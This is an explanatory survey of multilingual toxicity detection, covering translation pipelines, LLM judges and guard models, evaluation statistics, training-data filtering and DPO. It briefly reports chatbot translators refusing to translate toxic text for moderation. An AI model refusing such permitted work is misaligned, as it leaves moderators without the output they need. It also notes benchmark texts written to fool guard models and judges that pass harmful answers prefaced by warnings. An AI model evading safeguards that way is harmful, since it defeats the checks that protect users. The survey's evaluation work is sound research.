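Reading bytes makes the input much longer (each character of the Hindi script takes three bytes), so Google's engineers needed extra techniques to make the model fast enough. The model also still has to learn from data that a Hindi word in its own script is related to the same word in Latin letters, because the two have no bytes in common. And reading letter by letter doesn't help a model that doesn't know the idiom "krijg de tering", because the idiom is spelled correctly.

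### One Dutch insult, two uses of translation

Developers can translate either a toxicity classifier's training data or its input. In translate-train, they translate labelled English comments into the target language once and train a classifier on the result. In translate-then-classify, software translates every incoming message into English, and an English classifier labels it.

When developers use translate-train for Dutch, the translator might render "go to hell" in an English comment labelled toxic as "loop naar de hel". This is correct Dutch, and the classifier learns to flag it. But the training data is unlikely to include "krijg de tering", an insult that wishes a disease on someone, because a translator would rarely produce it from an English insult. The classifier must then rely on what its encoder learned about the idiom in pretraining.

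With translate-then-classify, the toxicity score depends on how the translator renders the idiom. "Drop dead" would probably score high, and the literal "get tuberculosis" much lower, since it reads like a clumsy remark about health. "Get lost" would still be hostile but much milder. A translator built on a chatbot might also refuse to translate the message.

Translation can soften insults. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini translated comments from Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, after it was shown examples that preserved the insults. On a scale from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone, raters gave 200 translations an average of 4.09 in Malay and 3.83 in Chinese, but only 2.49 in Tamil. Some Tamil translations kept the content but replaced insults with polite expressions. Only two people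 rated the Tamil, and they were strict, giving even the human-approved reference translations just 3.30. In translate-train, a polite translation of an insult would keep the label "toxic", and the classifier would learn to flag civil sentences.

### A comparison in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of translate-then-classify. It covers 17 languages and 27 pipelines, each a classifier with or without a translator, using ten datasets that people wrote and labelled. For each language, the researchers compared the best translation pipeline with the best classifier run on the original text.

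They treated classifiers differently depending on whether their training data matched the test data. The data match if the classifier was trained on part of the same dataset, such as French forum comments for a test on French forum comments. Otherwise the test involves a new source, labelling scheme or even language, which is the usual situation for a developer who downloads a finished classifier.

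The table shows AUC for nine of the languages. The number of documents each language has in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, is a rough measure of its resources.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Classifier trained on other data | Translate-then-classify | Classifier trained on matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
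| Portuguese | 190 | 0.69 | 0.79 | None available |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 58 | 0.92 | 0.89 | None available |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | 0.85 | None available |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | 0.67 | None available |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | None available |
| Amharic | 0.3 | None available | 0.99 | 0.88 |

In 13 of 16 languages, translation into English beat classifiers trained on other data. In three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish), it also beat classifiers trained on matching data, and in French and Italian it equalled them to two decimal places. A developer with no labels can therefore sometimes do as well as one who has them.

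Four of the 13 wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) are weak evidence for translation, because both methods had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Hindi also scored below 0.5, and all five languages come from the same dataset, which suggests something unusual about the data or its labels. Without these five and Hebrew, where both methods scored 0.44, translation won in nine of ten languages. That success rate is higher, but it doesn't cover the languages of southern India.

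Choosing the best pipeline after seeing the results also favours translation, because it has more combinations to choose from. When the researchers used the same classifier for both methods and varied only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the choice of classifier explains little of its advantage.

Translators built on chatbots also sometimes refused to translate toxic text because of their safety training, which left the classifier with nothing useful to score. Training Llama 3.1 further on ordinary translation examples reduced refusals in every language. It also raised AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more resources, but it could make detection worse in languages with fewer resources.

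### Least help where labels are scarcest

The researchers also kept the classifiers fixed and compared the benefit of translation across languages. With all four translation systems, the benefit grew with the number of web documents in the language. It also grew with translation quality for the two systems where they tested this. Each language had its own dataset, so a difference between two languages could come from the comments or the labels. The overall trend is more reliable, and it is expected, because a bad translation can lose the insult.

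Translation is often a poor substitute for labelled comments because languages that lack them tend to lack translated text too, for much the same reasons: little money, few researchers and little writing online. German has both labels and good machine translation, but a language with neither gets a poor translation and has no local classifier to fall back on. Widespread use of translate-then-classify could therefore improve moderation in most languages and still widen the gap between the best- and worst-served.

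Amharic is the exception. It has the fewest web documents of the 17 languages but the highest AUC, so the number of documents alone does not determine AUC. The score of 0.99 is so high for an English classifier on machine-translated text that the Amharic test set may be easy.

Machine translation has improved since that study. An automatic estimate in *Omnilingual MT* suggests that its best model conveys the core meaning of most sentences when translating into English from 440 of 1,560 languages, about twice as many as its predecessor. Only about 130 languages reach the higher standard that the developers call good, nearly the same number as before. The estimate uses Bible text, so the figures for slang are probably lower.

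### Toxicity that the translator adds

Machine translation can also introduce toxicity that was not in the original, which is called added toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured it in 2022 by translating 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a Meta model and checking the results against word lists. The English sentences were generated from templates (for example, "I am a disabled parent"), and none of them were flagged by the lists. The share of translations flagged ranged from 0% to 5% depending on the language, and was below 1% in all but 13 languages.

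Some cases were mistranslations. In the Catalan translation of "I'm a gangly child", a word for "bastard" replaced "gangly". Others were hallucinations, in which the translation added a vulgar word that matched nothing in the original. Sentences about sexual orientation were flagged 1.5% of the time, more than those about any other real identity. The word "queer" was a frequent source of errors. It appeared in about 780 sentences, of which 374 became toxic in Kinyarwanda but only 24 in Catalan.

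These results are dated, and they concern translation out of English. Translate-then-classify works on translations into English, and the problem seems to have been smaller in that direction. On more formal sentences, *No Language Left Behind* reported possible added toxicity in 0.27% of translations into English and 0.80% of those out of it. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) later found rates of up to 2.3% in a set of eight languages, using a trained classifier.

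*Omnilingual MT* reports the newest figures, which cover four systems and 207 languages. OmniTOX flagged at most 1.1% of translations into English and 0.07% of those out of English. These rates are encouraging, but the developers acknowledge that the test sentences were harmless and may rarely provoke the error. They also set the flagging thresholds on the same dataset.

Added toxicity causes false alarms in detection, but deleted toxicity, where the translation is milder than the original, matters more because it lets abuse through. Meta's researchers concentrated on added toxicity because users of translation software complain about it more. A moderator who relies on translation needs figures for both, but none of these studies counted deletions. Dan and colleagues therefore advise treating translation as a design choice with its own errors rather than a neutral first step.

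### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

CREST, which Bansal and Mishra of the security company Repello AI released in December 2025, is a translate-train system. It classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, so it covers dangerous requests as well as abuse. To choose the training languages, the developers translated the harmful requests in MultiJail into 100 languages, averaged the XLM-R vectors for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they took one or two languages with plenty of data, 13 in all, including English, Hindi, Finnish and Swahili. They then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R on the combined data.

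On translated versions of six safety tests, the larger model averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English. In 11 languages it had not been trained on, it averaged 84.8, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. Because the drop is only 1.5 points, the model's performance seems to transfer almost completely to these languages.

However, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, two of the six tests, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half of its requests are harmless, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7. The larger CREST model scored 78.1 on it in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The averages therefore greatly overstate how well its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests transfers across languages.

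The training and test data are both machine translations of English, so a classifier can score well and still miss local insults, as with Perspective's translated comments. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culture-specific material, the larger model's F1 was 56.8, compared with 69.4 for the smaller model. The larger model did better on the two toxicity test sets discussed earlier, with 79.9 on RTP-LX and 81.3 on PolygloToxicityPrompts.

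The evidence for the clusters themselves is mixed. On languages in the Indic cluster, a model trained only on Hindi data scored 86.3, and one trained only on Chinese scored 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model led the Hindi model by 0.8 points. Training on both languages gave the best result in each cluster, so variety or the larger amount of data may matter as much as similarity. A comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages would show how much the clustering contributes, but Bansal and Mishra do not report one.

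### Choosing a detector

The right choice depends mainly on whether labelled text of the same kind exists and how well software translates the language.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the same kind of text, as for Russian comments | A classifier trained on those labels | Accuracy on newer text and other websites |
| No matching labels but good translation, as for Ukrainian | Translate-then-classify | Refusals, softened insults and local idioms |
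| Neither labels nor good translation | A multilingual encoder trained on several related languages | Results on text that native speakers wrote and labelled |
| Disguised spellings or mixed scripts | A byte-level classifier | The spellings that local users prefer |
| A few known slurs that must never appear | A word list reviewed by native speakers | Harmless meanings and missing word forms |
| Little computing power or no internet connection | A small encoder such as CREST's 279-million-parameter version | False alarms on harmless text |

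In the third situation, developers can use even a few hundred labelled comments to check whether a detector ranks abuse above ordinary text in that language, and to set a threshold for the language instead of using the English one. If the comments include insults like "krijg de tering", developers can also add similar examples to the training data, as long as they keep a separate set for testing.

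## Language models as judges and guard models

Developers who have no trained classifier for a language can ask a general language model whether a text is toxic. Researchers do the same when they have too many answers for people to grade. For example, GPT-4o labelled the answers in IndicSafe, and GPT-5.2 labelled the 1.9 million answers behind the finding that some models are least safe in English. A judge that is more accurate in some languages than in others can distort comparisons between them, as Perspective API can.

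### How judges and guard models reach a verdict

An LLM judge is a general language model whose prompt contains a definition of toxicity and the text to rate. De Wynter and colleagues tested such judges on RTP-LX, using a prompt with a rating scale for each kind of harm, a set of shared values, some worked examples, and an instruction to consider how native speakers of the text's language would see it. The model writes out its ratings, and a program extracts the numbers. A user can change the definition just by editing the prompt.

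A guard model is also a language model, usually a small one, but its developers train it further on prompts and responses labelled according to a policy, which is a written list of forbidden categories. It answers in a fixed format, such as "unsafe" followed by a category, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. Some guard models apply only the policy they were trained on. Others, such as Llama Guard, accept a different list of categories in the prompt, but they may apply it less reliably than the list they were trained on because they have fewer examples of it.

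Suppose a Dutch football forum allows swearing but bans insults that wish a disease on someone. A moderator can write this rule into a judge's prompt and apply it immediately, whereas a guard model with a fixed policy against profanity will keep flagging ordinary swearing until someone retrains it. But the judge can apply the rule correctly only if it already recognizes that "krijg de tering" refers to a disease.

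Judges and guard models differ in how developers prepared them, whatever job they do. A company that prompts GPT-4o to screen each message to its chatbot is using a judge for a guard model's usual work. De Wynter and colleagues used a guard model, Llama Guard, as one of their judges.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of texts that a judge labels as people do, and it depends heavily on how common toxic texts are in the test. If 90 of 100 texts are toxic and a judge calls all of them toxic, its accuracy is 90%, although it can't tell an insult from a greeting. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

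κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, people call 90% of the texts toxic and the judge calls all of them toxic, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A second judge that catches 85 of the 90 toxic texts and wrongly flags five of the ten harmless ones is also 90% accurate, but its pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44.

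For ratings with more than two levels, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalizes mistaking a 1 for a 3 more than mistaking a 1 for a 2.

Kappa can be very low when nearly all texts get the same label. Suppose two judges each flag two of 100 texts, and they have no flagged text in common. They agree on 96 texts, yet kappa is −0.02, because they would agree about as often by chance. A study should report both figures, since the 96% shows that the judges rarely differ and the kappa shows that one judge's flags don't help predict the other's.

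### Ten judges in 2024

In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard and eight open chat models on RTP-LX, comparing each model's ratings with the majority vote of the human annotators. All ten models are now old, so their scores are of historical interest.

Most models had acceptable accuracy, but their agreement with human annotators was low after correcting for chance. The annotators' average weighted kappa with each other was 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, scoring 0.22 below that. The two Mistral models scored 0.33 and 0.34 below it, Gemma 7B 0.41 and Gemma 2B 0.54. Gemma 2B therefore had hardly any agreement with the annotators beyond chance, and it flagged up to 40% of the harmless completions.

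Llama Guard had the highest accuracy of the ten models but the second-lowest average kappa. It almost never flagged a harmless completion, but it failed to detect insults. Its accuracy was probably still high because the test covers eight kinds of harm and most texts contain only some of them, if any. For example, a model that always answers "no self-harm" will rarely be wrong about a set of insults.

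The judges recognised violence, sexual content and insults better than bias, identity attacks and microaggressions. A microaggression is a subtle slight against a group, such as asking someone "Where are you really from?" The models also tended to rate texts as either harmless or extreme, while people often chose the middle of the scale for texts that are harmful only in context.

Every model agreed with people less in languages with fewer resources, by up to about 10%. The differences between models were much larger, so a developer in 2024 had more to gain from choosing a better judge than from avoiding those languages. Within the Llama family, newer versions did better than older ones, but larger models did no better than smaller ones.

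### Judges and people in ten languages

Government institutes have since compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this joint exercise by Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and several other members of an international network for AI testing. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, requests about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model, which the paper does not name, judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people labelled the same answers. The exercise concerns safety rather than toxicity, but it is the broadest recent check of a judge against people in each language separately.

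| Language | Answers on which the judge and people differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of data in a language does not explain this order. The judge did much worse in Japanese than in Swahili, even though Japanese has far more digital text. The figure for Cantonese is low partly because its requests included no jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

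These percentages are not corrected for chance. On average, people found about 79% of the two models' answers acceptable, so a judge that accepted every answer would disagree with them about 21% of the time. If the share for Japanese was close to this average, the actual judge, which disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, did only slightly better.

Most disagreements between the judge and the human annotator arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what such a test requires and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan. These errors make a model look safer than it is, and collecting more answers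 does not average them out.

A judge's errors can also be larger than the effect that researchers want to measure. Safety in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English level, according to the human labels. A judge that is wrong about nearly a fifth of Japanese answers could erase or double that gap.

Vij and colleagues ran most tests only once and had few annotators per language, some of whom changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. They recommend blind labelling in future. If the annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, they may have agreed with it too readily, and the true discrepancies would then be larger.

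### Six judges on the same answers in translation

A judge should give the same verdict on an answer in Hindi as in English if the meaning is the same. In May 2026, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested this with six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They used GPT-4o Mini to write 300 answers to requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as hiring and credit scores, and 56 answers to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. They then used Google Translate to translate each answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

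The table shows how consistently each judge rated answers as safe or unsafe across the six languages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, but can handle more than two sets of ratings.

| Judge | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | Undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
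| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

On advice, Command A gave the same verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave almost every answer the same label and the few exceptions rarely matched across languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest agreement but the highest alpha, because it used both labels often and applied them fairly consistently. GPT-4o Mini gave every piece of advice the same verdict, so alpha can't be calculated. It was judging its own answers, but its uniform verdicts are only weak evidence that it favoured itself, since Command A, Llama and Gemma were nearly as uniform.

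The judges also disagreed with one another. On the English advice, they agreed 73.8% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04. Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe because a language model should not give it, a standard the other judges did not apply. On violence and crime, alpha was 0.60 in English but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Some researchers combine several judges into a jury and take the majority verdict. When the judges apply different standards of safety, that verdict reflects the most common standard, which may not be the users' own.

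Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared the reasons Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in English and Hindi. It labeled one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. At least one of these verdicts is wrong by the judge's own standard, but the study has no human labels to show which. Some of the inconsistency may come from the machine translations.

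### Reliability borrowed from English

Few researchers check their judges this closely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found 650 about LLM judges. Only 33 of these used a judge to grade outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings, and ten of the 33 relied on GPT models alone.

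In 23 of the papers, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4 to grade Arabic answers, citing its 85% agreement with people on English answers. In eight papers, researchers did not check the judge directly, and three of these involved grading low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

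Other papers report a single figure for all their languages combined. If a judge is right about 95% of 900 English texts and 60% of 100 Yoruba texts, its combined accuracy is 91.5%, and readers can learn almost nothing from that figure about its accuracy in Yoruba.

The review also includes studies that did check each language. Watts and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's in ten Indian languages. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.49 when GPT-4 chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when it rated a single answer. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Toxicity tests usually rate one answer at a time, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

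Three of the four papers on safety or toxicity in the review did not compare their language model judge's judgments with human ones. All three used the judge to grade replies to hate speech in English, Spanish, Italian and Basque.

### Judges against ordinary classifiers

Cheaper detectors can be more accurate than a judge. *Translate, then Detect*, the 17-language comparison of translation pipelines discussed earlier, also tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge on original comments and on their English translations. In six of the seven low-resource languages, translating the comments and running an ordinary English classifier was more accurate than using the judge. The judge also did better on translations than on originals in six of the seven. Across all 17 languages, the classifier's lead over the judge was small.

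This result is a reason for caution about using a small open model as a judge, but it is not strong evidence about current models, because the only judge tested was a small one from 2024. The comparison also used accuracy, which can be higher for a detector that favours the more common label.

### PolyGuard and the limits of its policy

Training a multilingual guard model requires far more labels than people can supply, so developers generate them with other models. *PolyGuard* describes a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and responses, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English examples, and a larger Llama model helped settle their disagreements. The developers then copied each English label to its translations. GPT-4o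 alone labelled the real conversations.

PolyGuard consists of three existing language models fine-tuned on this data. Given a user's prompt and, optionally, a chatbot's response, the models predict whether each is harmful, which categories of harm it falls under and whether the chatbot refused.

Three people checked 50 examples in each language other than English. Their majority labels for the originals and the translations matched almost perfectly (alpha 0.94), so translation rarely changed whether a text seemed harmful. The annotators agreed much less with one another about what was harmful (alpha 0.46), which limits how accurate any single set of labels can be.

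The best version of PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1 on harmful requests in its own test set, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. This comparison favors PolyGuard because the test set comes from the same English collection as most of its training data. On outside tests that include RTP-LX and MultiJail, it averaged 74.9, and the best rival, Aegis-Defensive, averaged 70.5.

Real conversations were more useful per example than translations. The best version did equally well on the outside tests whether the developers trained it only on translations or only on real conversations, although there were three times as many translations. However, training only on real conversations lowered its score on PolyGuard's own test set to 64.7. That test set consists of translations, so a guard trained on similar translations has an advantage.

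PolyGuard is much better at detecting dangerous requests than ordinary abuse. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful items in SALAD-Data, a safety dataset, but only 46.5% of toxic Thai tweets, even though Thai is one of its 17 languages. This is probably because its policy covers hazards such as crime, sexual content and hate rather than general rudeness. The same gap may explain why Llama Guard missed insults in RTP-LX. Anyone choosing a guard model to keep a forum civil should therefore check whether its policy mentions insults before comparing scores.

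### RabakBench and Singapore's languages

RabakBench tests detectors on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and insults are one of its six categories. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built it from 1,341 Singlish texts. They took some from local web forums and used models to write others meant to fool existing guard models. GPT-4o mini translated all the texts into the other three languages.

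The team compared six language models with six Singlish speakers on 50 examples, then labelled the texts by a vote of the best three models. Their agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 (kappa), well above the 2024 results on RTP-LX. This is encouraging evidence that judges can follow a local definition, but the sample was small, choosing the best three of six models raises the reported agreement, and the check covered only Singlish.

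The table shows F1 scores for some of the 13 detectors that Chua and colleagues tested, with an added row for a detector that flags every text. Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, that detector's F1 would be 2 × 0.766 ÷ (0.766 + 1), or 86.7%.

| Detector | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
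| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| Flags every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen developers, has the highest average at 82.3, just ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard at 81.7. Neither scores higher than the detector that flags everything. Both are surely more useful than that detector, but F1 can't show how much more on a test with so few harmless texts. Qwen3Guard's steady scores mean it catches most unsafe texts in all four languages. A developer would need its false-alarm rate to know how often it also flags harmless ones.

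WildGuard's F1 of 2.3 on Tamil means that it caught only about 1% of the unsafe texts. It does well on Singlish, which is based on English, so its main problem is with Tamil as a whole rather than with local slang. Chua and colleagues instead describe a "localization blind spot" for regional speech.

Slang sometimes causes false alarms. Singlish speakers may express frustration by talking about jumping onto the metro tracks, and most of the guard models flagged this as a self-harm risk. A Singaporean complaining about work could therefore receive a crisis message, but a detector that always ignored the phrase would miss someone who meant it.

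RabakBench is biased against some detectors. Language models wrote its hardest texts to fool five particular systems, including Llama Guard 3 and AWS Bedrock Guardrails, so those systems are tested on examples chosen because they fail on them. The Tamil results are also less certain than the others. In the test described earlier, GPT-4o mini softened some insults when translating into Tamil, but the translations in RabakBench keep the labels of the Singlish originals. A guard model that correctly passes a softened insult would therefore be marked wrong.

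### When to use a judge

The best argument for a judge is that it can be used for languages with little labelled data. A community that speaks Singlish or Papiamentu can describe what it considers abusive and test a judge on a few hundred comments, whereas training a classifier would take thousands. A judge can also consider the conversation if the prompt includes it, so it might recognise that "You jammy bastard" is friendly.

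Judges are less stable than classifiers that developers can download and keep. In RTP-LX, newer versions of the same model family rated texts differently from older ones, so updating the judge can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, as retraining Perspective API did. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues paraphrased the English advice without changing its substance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same safety verdict only 77.9% of the time. Vij and colleagues recommend testing a judge with different wordings and prompt languages before relying on it.

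Judges may also share blind spots with the models they grade. This is the same circularity that arises when Perspective API is used to filter data, label it and evaluate models. If GPT-4o misses an insult, PolyGuard may miss it too, because it was trained partly on GPT-4o's labels. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since most large models are trained on much of the same web text.

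A developer can reasonably have a guard model or classifier screen all messages, send the uncertain ones to a judge, and have people review a sample of both. This costs less than judging every message, but it fails if the first detector is confidently wrong, as WildGuard is in Tamil, because those messages never reach the judge.

### Validating a judge in a new language

Speakers of the language should label a sample of the kind of text that the judge will rate, not translated English insults. The sample should also include harmless texts that look toxic, such as quoted abuse and swearing between friends, to reveal false alarms. Several people should label each text, since their agreement shows how well a judge can realistically do. A kappa of 0.45 between the judge and people is poor if people reach 0.80 with each other, but respectable if they reach only 0.50.

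The review's checklist includes reporting statistical uncertainty for each language. If a judge catches 40 of 50 toxic texts, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. With 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. A few hundred texts per language are therefore enough to rule out a bad judge but not to rank two good ones.

Misses and false alarms need separate figures, which also make it possible to correct a result. If a judge catches a share s of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

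true toxic share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers in both English and Swahili. In English, the judge flags 90% of toxic answers and 2% of non-toxic ones, so correcting for its errors gives a true toxic share of about 11%. In Swahili, it flags 60% of toxic answers and 4% of non-toxic ones, which gives about 14%. The model is therefore more toxic in Swahili, although the judge flagged the same share in both languages. The correction works only if the labelled sample used to estimate these rates resembles the answers under test, and it becomes unreliable when the judge flags toxic and non-toxic answers at similar rates.

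Researchers should keep the labelled sample private so that future models can't train on it, and rerun the judge on it whenever the judge or its prompt changes. They should also test a word list and a translate-then-classify pipeline on the same sample, since either may outperform the judge.

Finally, they should record who labelled the answers, because speakers of one language can live under different norms and laws. In the joint testing exercise, a Canadian team labelled the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was acceptable. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, annotators could have labelled the same answer as a violation.

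## Filtering training data and tuning the model

Judges and guard models deal with toxic text after it has been written. Developers can also try to build a model that rarely writes it, by removing toxic text from the pretraining data or by training the model further on chosen examples. Filtering requires a detector for every language covered, and researchers measure the effect of tuning with toxicity scores or a judge's verdicts, so the weaknesses of those tools affect both methods.

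### How a filter chooses what a model reads

A filtering pipeline begins with a huge collection of web pages. Software identifies the language of each page, discards spam and broken text, and scores the rest for toxicity. Developers then drop pages that score above a threshold or give them less weight in training. According to Dan and colleagues, early pipelines used lists of bad words, while current ones often use toxicity classifiers.

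Even an accurate classifier discards a lot of harmless text, because most pages are harmless. Suppose 1% of a million pages are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless pages. It removes 8,000 toxic pages and 9,900 harmless ones, and leaves 2,000 toxic pages in the data. A higher threshold, such as the 0.9 or 0.95 that Jigsaw recommended, keeps more harmless pages but also more toxic ones.

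Filters usually cover some languages better than others. If 1% of pages are toxic in both English and Hausa, and the filter removes 80% of the toxic pages in English but none in Hausa, toxic pages will be about five times as common in the Hausa data. Cleaner English data may reduce toxicity in Hausa a little, since the languages share the model's weights, but it won't address insults that exist only in Hausa. A bad Hausa classifier could do more harm than none. If it wrongly flags a tenth of harmless pages, the model loses a tenth of its text in a language that already had little, and the lost pages may be mostly those that use dialect or reclaimed words.

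The multilingual web collection mC4 has a strict filter that excludes a page for a single listed obscenity. Google trained the multilingual model mT5 on this collection. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, gave several models toxic sentences to complete and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. The large version of mT5 averaged 24.5, Aya Expanse 23.1 and BLOOM 19.9. These scores give no sign that the filter helped, but they are only a rough check on it, because the models differ in many other ways and a completion can simply repeat the prompt's insults.

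Filtering toxic text out of the training data should make a model less likely to produce it, without requiring extra computation when the model is in use. But a model trained on no toxic text may not represent toxicity clearly enough for anyone to suppress it later. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by training small models on mixtures of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic data were more toxic before any intervention, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly. Editing their activations then removed toxicity with less damage to their other abilities.

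Developers who release a model without further treatment have good reason to filter its training data, but those who will detoxify it afterwards might keep a little toxic text, provided that the detoxification works in every language the model writes. Nobody can assume that it works in Hausa, so the experiment is a weak argument for leaving abusive Hausa text in the data.

Dropping whole pages also loses useful text. If one reply in a long thread about bicycle repair is abusive, a filter that scores the thread by its worst sentence discards the repair advice, while one that uses the average score keeps the abuse. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the data instead. Their pipeline guides a language model to find the toxic parts of a document and reword them while preserving the meaning, so developers can use the rewritten collection in place of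 the original. They argue that detoxification should start with the data because tuning and steering can't completely suppress what a model has already learned from toxic text.

For large collections, rewriting takes much more compute than scoring, because a language model has to generate new text as well as read the old. It also requires a model that writes the language well and recognises its insults. The same requirements limit classifiers in low-resource languages. A bad rewriter can do more harm than a bad filter, which only removes text, because it can add unnatural sentences to the training data of languages that already have little natural text.

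### Clean text, refusals and preferences

Developers can tune a finished model in three main ways. One is supervised fine-tuning on clean text, which makes civil examples more probable but never shows the model what to avoid.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but, as noted earlier, has little effect on its tone.

In preference tuning, each prompt comes with two responses, and the model learns to favour one over the other. For the prompt "The referee was", the preferred response might be "too far away to see the foul" and the rejected one "a blind idiot". The preferred response can also be a refusal, so developers can combine preference tuning with refusal training.

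The preference-tuning experiments below all use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, DPO tries to minimise

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt |
| y⁺, y⁻ | The preferred and the rejected response |
| π(y\|x) | The probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x |
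| π₀(y\|x) | The same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training |
| β | A constant, often 0.1; a larger value keeps the model closer to its frozen copy |
| σ | The function used earlier that turns any number into a probability |

Each fraction shows how much more or less probable a continuation has become since training began. At the start both fractions are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and cuts that of the rejected one to a hundredth of its starting value, the loss falls to 0.46 with β = 0.1.

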